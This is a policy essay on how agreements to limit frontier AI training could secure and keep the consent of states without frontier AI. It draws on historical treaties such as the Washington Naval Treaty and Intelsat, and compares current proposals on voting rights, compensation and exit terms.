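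In the 1944 negotiations over the IMF, the Western powers wanted votes weighted in their favour, and smaller countries feared that later policy changes would hurt them. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, the researchers' summary for general readers, quotes an adviser to the US State Department who argued that small countries were much safer because they could withdraw, and that the larger members' awareness of this "acts as a brake" on how they used their votes. Poland withdrew in 1950, Cuba in 1964 and Indonesia in 1965. The adviser worked for the strongest founder, which had an interest in making weighted votes sound harmless, so the quotation is better evidence of how Americans justified the withdrawal clause than of what persuaded smaller countries to join.

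Daßler and colleagues don't claim that voting rules cause exit clauses. Founders choose both at the same time, for reasons that are hard to measure, such as how much each state expects to gain. The data also can't show which states asked for a clause. Most of these organisations provide services or coordinate policy, whereas a ban on frontier AI would tempt members more strongly to leave while others remained bound. The researchers used an organisation's enforcement powers as a rough sign of that temptation and found no significant link with exit clauses.

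They also say, citing an earlier study by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, that exit clauses don't make withdrawal more likely. In their model, this is because a majority will avoid driving out members that it knows can leave. But they also say in their working paper that the European Union's exit clause probably made Brexit easier by reducing its cost. And they expect the protection to weaken when power shifts among members, because states may then use exit clauses to leave rather than to bargain. The finding is therefore little reassurance that a country rapidly gaining the ability to build frontier AI would stay in an agreement.

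### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they scrap the capital ships under construction (battleships and other large warships with heavy guns) and start no new ones for ten years. He also proposed fixing the three fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, which would limit Japan's fleet to 60% of the size of America's.

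The five-power treaty of February 1922 adopted that ratio. It set long-term limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, according to the official text in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). When France ratified the treaty, it declared that these figures didn't reflect the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests.

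Japan's naval planners believed they needed at least 70% of the American fleet's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), American planners largely agreed and therefore insisted on 60%. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, overruled the officers who protested and accepted 60%, arguing that Japan needed good relations with the United States and relief for its finances.

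According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet. The treaty's scrapping lists include 13 American capital ships then under construction and six Japanese ones. Japan's alternative was a naval race against a much richer country, and that race could easily have left it with less than 60%.

In return, Katō obtained Article XIX, which prohibited new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States couldn't strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, although Hawaii was exempt, and Britain couldn't strengthen Hong Kong. An American fleet would therefore have had to fight Japan far from a well-equipped base. Japan accepted the same restriction on several of its own islands. In December 1921 the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that Japan's foreign minister would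 yield on the ratio as part of a wider Pacific agreement that included fortifications (Warren, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*). As part of the wider agreement, Japan also lost its alliance with Britain, which a separate four-power treaty ended.

The naval treaty ran until 31 December 1936. If no party gave notice by the end of 1934, it would stay in force until two years after a party gave notice. Notice from any one party would end the treaty for all five. The negotiators seem to have expected the ratio to last beyond 1936, since their replacement schedules ran to 1942, when Japan would have nine capital ships and the United States and Britain 15 each. A party could ask for an earlier conference if its security needs changed, but the others had to agree to any amendment.

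Opposition grew inside the Japanese navy. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the conflict between the Navy Ministry's leaders, who supported arms limits, and officers on the Naval General Staff. The conflict reached a crisis over the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended the limits to cruisers and other smaller ships. The head of the General Staff, a different Admiral Katō, rejected a 60% limit on heavy cruisers and called 70% the minimum for national security, according to an American telegram published by the US State Department. The Japanese government signed the treaty despite his objection.

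The dispute also became public. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's public relations, describes how journalists argued for the rival naval factions during the 1920s. The navy lost control of the debate after the London conference and Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931, and began campaigning openly in mid-1933 to regain it.

In December 1934 Japan decided to end the Washington Treaty. Senior naval authorities joyfully sent the news by wireless to squadrons and bases, according to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934). Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed, so it acted alone. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito told the American government that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and negotiate a fairer agreement. Hull (1934), the American secretary of state, replied in *Press Release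 Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure without equal fleets, and noted that the treaty still had two years to run. No agreement preserving the ratio followed, and the treaty, including Article XIX, expired at the end of 1936.

There is little evidence that the fixed term secured Japan's acceptance. The accounts of Katō's decision emphasise money, relations with the United States and fortifications. The term may still have helped him answer officers who thought 60% was too low, since Japan could reconsider the limit within 15 years.

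The term did make the treaty easier to end, because one government could legally end it for everyone. An American telegram from that month, also published by the US State Department, argued against penalising Japan for something it had a legal right to do. But a permanent treaty might not have restrained Japan either. The same telegram accused Japan of having violated the Nine-Power Treaty, which the Washington conference had produced to protect China and had no expiry date.

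The rigid ratio may have done more damage than the length of the treaty's term. Japan couldn't move from 60% to 65% without the other powers' consent, so its government had to choose between accepting an unpopular limit and ending the whole treaty.

### Intelsat's interim terms

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, also began on very unequal terms. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements to create it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the voting rules in detail.

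Votes depended on each member's use of the system, estimated at first from international telephone traffic. Some long-distance domestic calls also counted, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the American share. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. The interim agreements also prohibited separate regional satellite systems, so the other members accepted both a minority of the votes and a ban on a capability.

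The United States held a majority of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, which required some European support. For decisions on subjects such as the budget and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

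The European governments accepted because they had no good alternative. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Members also got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Their companies could win contracts if they were competitive on price and quality. The United States wanted a quick agreement, so it promised to renegotiate the terms later.

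Intelsat's interim agreements required the United States to convene negotiations for a permanent arrangement, which had to protect members' investments and give all of them a part in setting policy. Talks began in 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that became the basis for the final text, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They limited the United States to 40% of the votes however much it used the system. They also transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979 and created a procedure for approving separate systems, although the United States had wanted to keep the ban on regional ones.

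The renegotiation took about four years, during which the United States kept its majority. It could have delayed further, but it had reasons to keep its partners satisfied. It wanted a global system that would win support during the Cold War, and the network needed ground stations in other countries.

Unlike Japan, Intelsat's partners got a larger share without having to end the agreement. But the comparison can't show how much the promised renegotiation mattered, because Intelsat's members were mostly American allies sharing a profitable service, while Japan and the United States were preparing for a possible war. Intelsat still offers negotiators of an AI agreement an alternative to a ban that simply expires. They could bar a state from frontier training for ten years, then allow it to train under inspection if it met safety standards set out in the original agreement.

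### Letting a state leave an AI agreement

A government will more readily sign an AI ban that it can easily leave. But it may want to leave just when its own developers become able to build dangerous systems, which is when the other members most need it to stay.

Daßler and colleagues' model includes this temptation as γ, the gain from leaving while the others remain bound. If membership is worth θ and leaving costs w, a state will stay as long as

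θ ≥ γ − w

Suppose membership is worth 5 to a state. When it signs, it can't train a frontier system, so γ is only 1. Years later, γ has risen to 8, and the state leaves if it loses nothing by doing so. If it would lose 4 by leaving, it would gain only 4 overall, so it prefers to stay.

But an exit cost of 4 would have been too high at the start. With γ at 1, a majority could have imposed policies that left the state 3 worse off than if it had never joined, and the state still wouldn't have left. If it foresaw this, it would refuse to sign unless the voting rules protected it. Exit should therefore be easy for a state far from the frontier and become harder as its capability grows. An agreement could tie the notice period and the size of any deposit to the computing capacity on the state's territory.

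| Condition on leaving | How it discourages a dangerous exit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Gives the others time to respond before the state can lawfully train | The state can prepare during the notice period |
| Return of equipment | Removes chips that the state received for joining | The state may refuse, and inspectors can't confirm that it has deleted every copy of a model |
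| Loss of access | Takes effect at once and needs no cooperation from the departing state | Matters less once the state can build its own systems |
| Exit only at review dates | Makes departures predictable | A state that can't leave lawfully may cheat in secret |

Notice of withdrawal is useful only if it lasts longer than the departing state would need to build a forbidden system, and if the limit and inspections continue until the notice period ends. If a country needs 18 months to finish a data centre and train a model, three months' notice gives the other members little protection. Even two years' notice would not prevent planning. Japan spent much of its notice period designing battleships nearly twice as large as the naval treaty allowed, and began building the first, the Yamato, in November 1937.

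A government may want to leave the International Criminal Court when prosecutors investigate its citizens. Under the court's founding treaty, a state must give a year's notice, and its departure doesn't end cases already under way. An AI agreement could similarly require inspectors to finish any open investigation before a withdrawal took effect.

Getting equipment back works best if the agreement's members lease chips to a state instead of giving them away. They could also keep the chips in data centres outside its territory, but the state would then have less protection if its supplier cut it off unfairly. If the state holds the chips at home, paying a deposit would give it a reason to return them. Poor countries may be unable to afford a deposit, but they are usually also the furthest from building a frontier system.

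Loss of access is the easiest penalty to impose, and it discourages states that depend heavily on foreign models from leaving. But it has the least effect on the state that others worry about most, one that leaves to train its own frontier system, because that state expects to replace the access it loses. Loss of access should therefore supplement the other conditions.

Allowing exit only at review dates gives everyone time to plan, but several states might leave together, and a state that a majority has treated badly would have to wait to leave. The International Criminal Court's treaty avoids this wait by letting a state leave immediately if it rejects an amendment that the other members have adopted. Immediate exit from an AI agreement would be too dangerous because the state would be free to train at once. An outvoted state could instead reject a stricter training limit and stay under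 the old one until the next review, when it could leave.

Frontier states need different exit terms from other members. If the United States or China left and resumed unrestricted training, the excluded states would still be subject to the ban but would have lost much of what they accepted it for. Daßler and colleagues suggest exit penalties for powerful members. A frontier state could, for example, forfeit the deposit that guarantees other countries' access to its models. Its departure should also free the excluded states to leave at once. Under the naval treaty, one party's notice ended the agreement for everyone. That rule could apply only to frontier states, so the agreement would continue if a smaller member left.

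## What current and proposed AI agreements ask of states without frontier AI

No international agreement yet bans a state from training frontier AI, so nobody has tried these voting rules, deposits and exit terms in such a ban. Researchers have drafted agreements that would impose one, and governments have set up several looser bodies since 2025. For each, a government without frontier AI can ask what it would give up, what it would get, how much say it would have, and how it could leave.

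### A halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty its staff published in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using today's safe applications.

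According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would require developers to get approval for any training run above 10²² computing operations and would ban runs above 10²⁴. It would cap post-training, which adapts a model after its main training, at 10²³.

These limits are far below the frontier. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling. The ban would also cover models that few people would call frontier AI. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. If a government trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens to work well in the national language, it would use about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. To comply using the same text, it would have to keep the model below about 11 billion parameters.

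States would also have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Such a cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might have one. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of capacity, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in under three weeks and the ban threshold in about five years.

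The draft also restricts research, including work on better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips and new ways to make them. This might cost the Netherlands or South Korea, which earn a lot from the chip industry, more than the training ban would.

The United States and China would accept the same limits as other states, which makes the draft fairer than the non-proliferation treaty, but they would have more power over decisions. The two countries would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body, which could revise the training limits subject to the Council's veto. A Korean laboratory would need on-site approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for a training run between the two thresholds.

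Other members could request short-notice inspections, send staff to the division that controls research, and attend a review conference every three years. But amendments need consensus only within the Council, so the two founders could apparently change a middle power's obligations without its agreement. Scher and colleagues think the Council might later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. Most governments could not hope for a seat on those terms, though the Dutch government could.

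Most states would gain protection from catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do a state 100 units of harm, and giving up the forbidden training and research would do it 5. If its government believes the agreement makes a catastrophe 10 percentage points less likely, the protection is worth 10 units, twice what the state gives up. If the government puts the reduction at 2 points, the protection is worth 2 units and the state loses 3 overall. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the risks better, so they are counting on sceptical governments to raise their estimates.

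Even a worried government might stay out, because a halt by the United States and China would protect it whether or not it signed. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions if those offers fail. In MIRI's summary, none of the draft's fifteen articles is mainly about benefits for the other members.

The draft is much more specific about penalties. Article XII lets members act against any state or group on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They could restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could launch narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved, and the Council would review whether they were necessary and proportionate.

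MIRI cites the Security Council's powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for lawful force. The comparison is weak for a state that refuses to sign the AI agreement, because UN members consented to the Security Council's powers when they joined, while that state has not consented to the agreement. Unless the Security Council authorised an attack on the state or the attackers could claim self-defence, the Charter would prohibit the attack, and a signature obtained by threatening it would be void.

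Under MIRI's draft, a member could leave after twelve months' notice. During that year, the Council and the technical body could act to ensure it kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the member would have to cooperate. If it later started building superintelligence, Article XII would apply to it as a non-member. In the model by Daßler and colleagues, a right to leave protects a weak state because the state can return to its earlier position. The draft mostly prevents that return, for understandable safety reasons, so weaker members would have to rely on voting rules or guaranteed benefits for protection, and the draft gives them little through either.

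### An American-led project with partners

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, proposes building AGI under shared control. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The note is unfinished and its author doesn't plan to develop it, but it is unusually concrete. It borrows from the early Intelsat, and the United States would likewise start with a majority of the votes.

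The nine founders of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could join only later, because Forethought wants to keep open the possibility that China will join.

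Votes would follow ownership, so the United States, with 52% of the equity, could decide most questions alone. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, or slightly under 2% each on average. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

The partners influence only major decisions, such as which values to build into the AI, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Forethought's main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of five of its eight partners, and any four could block a decision.

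The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This could remove the partners' power entirely, because companies may own equity but can't vote with it. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The American 52% would then be 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. A partner government should therefore insist on the founders' test, even if its own share of the votes looks reasonable.

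The proposal also gives founders physical means of restraining the United States. Half of the project's computing power would be outside American territory, and the leaders of every founding state could shut down its data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted models, and nobody could decrypt them without two-thirds of the founders.

States outside the project would have none of these safeguards. They would be in good standing if they didn't train models with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission and didn't attack its members. In return they could buy access to some models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. They would also get a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. A state that lost good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

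Each country's share of the profit would be modest. Countries in good standing would receive 10% of the profit, half of it split equally and half according to population. If 180 countries qualified and the project distributed $1 trillion in profit in one year, a country with 1% of their combined population would receive about $780 million. For a country of 80 million people, that is roughly $10 per person.

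Only members could buy frontier chips, so a state that stayed outside would fall behind in domestic computing power even if it kept every promise. The members would also decide whether an outsider was in good standing. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the project's board, so a country whose only stake was its share of the profits would have no seat. Przeworski warned against letting one side decide what a bargain leaves open, and his warning applies fully to these terms.

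Forethought argues that other countries would accept because the alternative may be an American project in which they have no part. This is close to Gruber's go-it-alone power. The proposal sets a date for reconsidering the terms, no later than 2045 or five years after someone develops AGI, whichever comes first. By then, though, the United States might no longer need its partners. The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause for members. An outsider could exceed the training limit, but would lose its benefits.

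### Chips in return for regulation

In his 2024 plan, Belfield asks states without frontier AI to regulate it rather than forgo it. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier developers. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier AI together.

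Under this plan, a state could end its own exclusion by passing and enforcing the required laws, and it wouldn't need anyone's vote to try. That makes the exclusion less permanent than a cut-off date or a fixed list of founders would. But how much the offer is worth depends on who writes the standards and who runs the inspections. The exporting states could also add conditions unrelated to safety, because they would still control the chips.

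The table compares all three proposals on the same questions. For Belfield's plan, the entries on votes and exit are inferences from how the plan would work.

| | MIRI's halt | Forethought's joint project | Belfield's chip plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state without frontier AI gives up | Training above 10²⁴ operations and some research | Training above 10²⁷ operations without permission | The freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated |
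| What it gets | Less risk of catastrophe, and perhaps security and access to AI infrastructure | Paid model access, AI trade and a small share of profits | The right to import advanced chips |
| Its say | No vote unless the Council admits it | No seat on the board unless it invests | Depends on who runs the agency |
| How it leaves | A year's notice, with penalties if it later builds superintelligence | By exceeding the limit and losing its benefits | By dropping its rules and losing new chips |

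### Pax Silica

Existing arrangements require much less. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica in December 2025, with the stated aim of reducing "coercive dependencies" in technology supply chains. The State Department announced a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. The American public broadcaster VOA (2026) reported that the signatories were those six states plus Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

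The ten governments say they will cooperate to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security. They also call for coordinated action against economic coercion and for protection of the ports, energy systems and networks that AI depends on. VOA's account mentions no limit on what the signatories may train and no guarantee that they will receive chips or models.

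The declaration is probably not legally binding. States usually use declarations for political commitments, and VOA mentions no ratification. If so, a signatory could leave by ceasing to take part, but it couldn't sue the United States for cutting it off. Japan and South Korea had joined Pax Silica before the June 2026 cut-off, and membership did not exempt them.

The ten signatories do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, two of the most important places in the chip supply chain. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

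### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has sponsored a rival body that is easier to join, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries besides China (Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*).

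At least eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted by the business outlet Yicai (2026) said there were 38 founding members by November.

China's foreign ministry describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental organisation (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a regional communications body for the former Soviet states. None of these functions would stop a member from training a model. The benefits are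 access to AI technology and help building skills, but the published descriptions give no amounts.

The founding agreement is a treaty, so it can create legal duties for the states that accept it. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November 2026. China was the first country to do so (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026).

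Russia's government accepted the agreement less than two weeks later and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru (2026). The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) gives 26 November as both the date the agreement enters into force and the date of the Russian decree accepting it. The site may have confused the two dates, so the agreement may not be in force yet.

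Xinhua, RCC and Klerk.ru describe the organisation's purpose but not how its members vote or leave. A government considering joining should first read the treaty's articles on voting and withdrawal. If China held a veto or controlled the budget, a smaller member would have less say than the organisation's talk of broad consultation suggests. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention's default rules would apply, and they make leaving difficult.

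### The United Nations bodies

The UN General Assembly created the most inclusive of the new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. The Dialogue is meant to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

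The panel has 40 members and will publish an annual assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. When the General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports an objection to the appointments on the grounds that the panel's mandate went too far. The Assembly approved them overwhelmingly despite strong American opposition, according to the Associated Press.

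The United States was thus outvoted in a body where every state has one vote, as it often was in UNESCO. It lost little, because the panel can only report and the Dialogue can only discuss. No state gives up anything, and those without frontier AI get an equal vote in the Assembly and a source of scientific advice that doesn't come from an American or Chinese company. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said this would let governments take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

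### The US–China talks

In September 2026, the United States and China, the two states that would run MIRI's Executive Council, created a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet promises only an exchange of views on risks and benefits (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). According to Reuters' sources, cited by VOA, the channel was not yet operating in mid-November, and senior officials were relying mainly on direct contact.

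Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the more general Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

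BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports that the US and Chinese leaders agreed to establish basic safety guardrails. Negotiators shouldn't rely on that report without an official text to confirm it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

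The incident channel planned in these talks resembles one of the early steps in MIRI's staged plan for reaching its agreement. Those steps include a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, secure channels between officials, and advance notice of major training runs. Verifiable limits on training come later, and other countries join after that. But Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a leading country shouldn't open its technology to others (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen he also opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

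Other governments have no part in these talks and no obligations under them. But the two countries could settle the main terms of a later agreement before any other government sees a draft.

### What excluded governments have accepted so far

Governments without frontier AI have readily joined forums. None of the arrangements, however, is known to limit what they themselves may train.

| Arrangement | States taking part | Legal status | Known limit on members' own training |
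|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 | Probably a political commitment | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories | Treaty that binds states once they accept it and it enters into force | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Advice and discussion | None |
| US–China talks | 2 | No published treaty | None |

Their stated reasons for joining are mostly about influence and development. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said the new organisation could become a leading institution for shaping global AI (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). RCC, whose members include six of the original founders, called for balanced rules that also served countries still building their digital capacity. Brazil sent its minister for public-sector management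 and innovation to the signing. Statements like these show that governments want a say in AI governance and access to technology, but not whether they would accept foreign inspectors in their data centres.

Some governments keep ties with both camps. India and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, but both belong to BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. Russia promotes its approach to governing AI through BRICS, among other forums, according to Klerk.ru. Within ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, Singapore signed the American-led declaration, while Indonesia, Laos, Vietnam and Brunei signed the Chinese-led treaty.

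None of the founders of the Chinese-led organisation named by Xinhua, Reuters, RCC and Fudan University signed the San Francisco Declaration, but these accounts leave several Asian and African founders unnamed. Neither arrangement's text is known to forbid joining the other. A government that could join both would gain a second source of technology, and so a better alternative if one supplier cut it off. It might be less free to join both if the San Francisco signatories turned their promise to stop smuggling into strict rules about sharing technology with China's partners.

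That promise is the closest any of these states has come to accepting a limit. But it restricts what they let others obtain, and most of the signatories have technology or investments they want to protect anyway. Russia's acceptance of the Shanghai agreement is stronger evidence of commitment than a signature, but the organisation it commits to seems to place little burden on its members.

The non-proliferation treaty's early members also gave up something most of them had no plan to use. Complying with an AI ban would be harder for a government that had to cancel a funded training project, or let inspectors into a national laboratory, because of a decision it had opposed. No government has yet faced that choice. The frontier states haven't offered to limit themselves, so a middle power's refusal today might mean only that it won't accept a one-sided ban.

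### A small founding group or wide membership

A small group of states can act faster than a large one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two governments could therefore achieve something useful before anyone else joined. By comparison, the WHO's members are still negotiating the annex to the Pandemic Agreement. A small group can also revise a limit faster when the technology changes, which is why Scher and colleagues want as few states as possible to vote on amendments.

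The case for wide membership is strongest when the limit on training compute is low. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 290,000 H100 chips for 100 days. Intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre that large from abroad. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 290 chips for the same period, and they would fit in one room. To enforce a limit that low, the founders would need police, customs officers and courts in many countries to look for small clusters and report them. A government that had no part in writing the rules could sign and then give the search very little money or staff. TRIPS had similar compliance problems.

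Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ could thus work with fewer willing governments than MIRI's. But the higher limit would also permit far more capable systems. A founding group that wanted the stricter limit would have to offer other states more, because it would depend on their daily cooperation.

The choice of founding states matters as well as their number. The United States and China have the leading developers, but chip suppliers such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could weaken even a high limit on training by staying out. Forethought's list of founders includes suppliers but not China, while MIRI's starts with China and leaves out the suppliers. An agreement to limit frontier training would probably need both China and the suppliers from the start.

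Forethought suggests that a group of middle-power democracies could agree on terms among themselves before negotiating with the United States. Together they could offer money, talent and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold equipment and access to their markets. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to take more drastic steps if they come to believe that AGI is close. Each government would also have to turn down any better deal that Washington offered it separately.

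The United States and China could settle the training limit and the methods of inspection first, since both have to accept them and nobody else can make up for their refusal. They should leave compensation, voting rights and exit terms until the chip suppliers and a group of middle powers have joined the negotiations, even if that takes some months longer. Those terms will determine whether other states cooperate, and once two rivals have reached a delicate compromise on them, neither will want to reopen it for a third country.

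## How to tell that consent is failing

A government that has stopped accepting a regime will usually first try something less damaging to itself than leaving, such as voting against decisions, paying late or quietly ignoring a ruling. Formal notice of withdrawal is therefore a late sign that consent is failing, though most complaints don't amount to a crisis.

### From protest votes to exit

The table lists the main forms of failing consent, roughly from mild to severe.

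| Form | What an observer can measure | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Protest votes | How often a state votes against the majority, compared with earlier years | A show for voters at home by a government that will comply anyway |
| Late payment | Days overdue, compared with the state's own record | A budget crisis |
| Refusal to carry out decisions | Share of the state's obligations met by the deadline | Lack of money, staff or legal powers |
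| Rival institutions | New bodies with the same tasks, and where the state sends its money and senior officials | A need for regional cooperation |
| Notice of withdrawal | The date of the notice and the length of the waiting period | A bargaining move that the state will take back |
| Exit | The date membership ends | A temporary absence, or a state leaving because the others have suspended it |

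Japan's dispute with the International Whaling Commission included several of these forms. In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling by the required three-quarters majority. Japan voted against it but remained a member for another 36 years, and for most of that time it caught whales under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme didn't qualify for the exemption. In September 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling, and Japan announced its withdrawal that December. Until then, its membership status gave no sign that its consent was failing.

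### The 2015 vote on relocating asylum seekers

A European Union decision shows how states can fail to comply with a regime while remaining members. In 2015 large numbers of asylum seekers arrived in Greece and Italy. On 22 September the EU's interior ministers decided to relocate 120,000 of them to other member states over two years, on top of the 40,000 places that governments had already agreed to provide.

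The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2015/1601* (2015) was based on Article 78(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which covers emergencies caused by a sudden inflow of people. Such a decision needs only a qualified majority, normally at least 55% of the participating states, representing at least 65% of their combined population. The minister who chaired the meeting said he would have preferred consensus but couldn't get it (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU, 2015).

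The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against the plan and Finland abstained. The four opponents had about a tenth of the participating states' population, far too little to block it. European Sources Online's *Extraordinary Justice and Home Affairs Council, Brussels, 22 September 2015* (2015) calls majority voting highly unusual on such a sensitive issue. Maggi and Morelli's model favours unanimity on high-stakes questions like this one.

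Hungary had turned down a version of the plan that would have helped it. According to ECRE (2015), a network of refugee organisations, 54,000 of the 120,000 places were originally for asylum seekers in Hungary. The government refused to take part on those terms. Hungary's own share under the final plan was only about 1,300 people. The original offer was worth less than it appears, because most asylum seekers in Hungary were already travelling on to Germany. But the refusal suggests that the government objected to compulsory quotas as such, and that more compensation would probably not have changed its mind.

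After the vote, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would not implement the quotas, according to a news report archived by UNHCR. Slovakia and Hungary asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the decision, and the court refused on 6 September 2017. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, had already begun proceedings against the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland. It referred all three countries to the court that December, according to Wired-Gov's *Relocation* (2017).

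On 2 April 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Commission v Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic* that all three states had broken EU law and couldn't use internal security or alleged faults in the relocation scheme as excuses. The scheme had ended two and a half years earlier, so the ruling couldn't force any relocations. A first ruling of this type also carries no fine.

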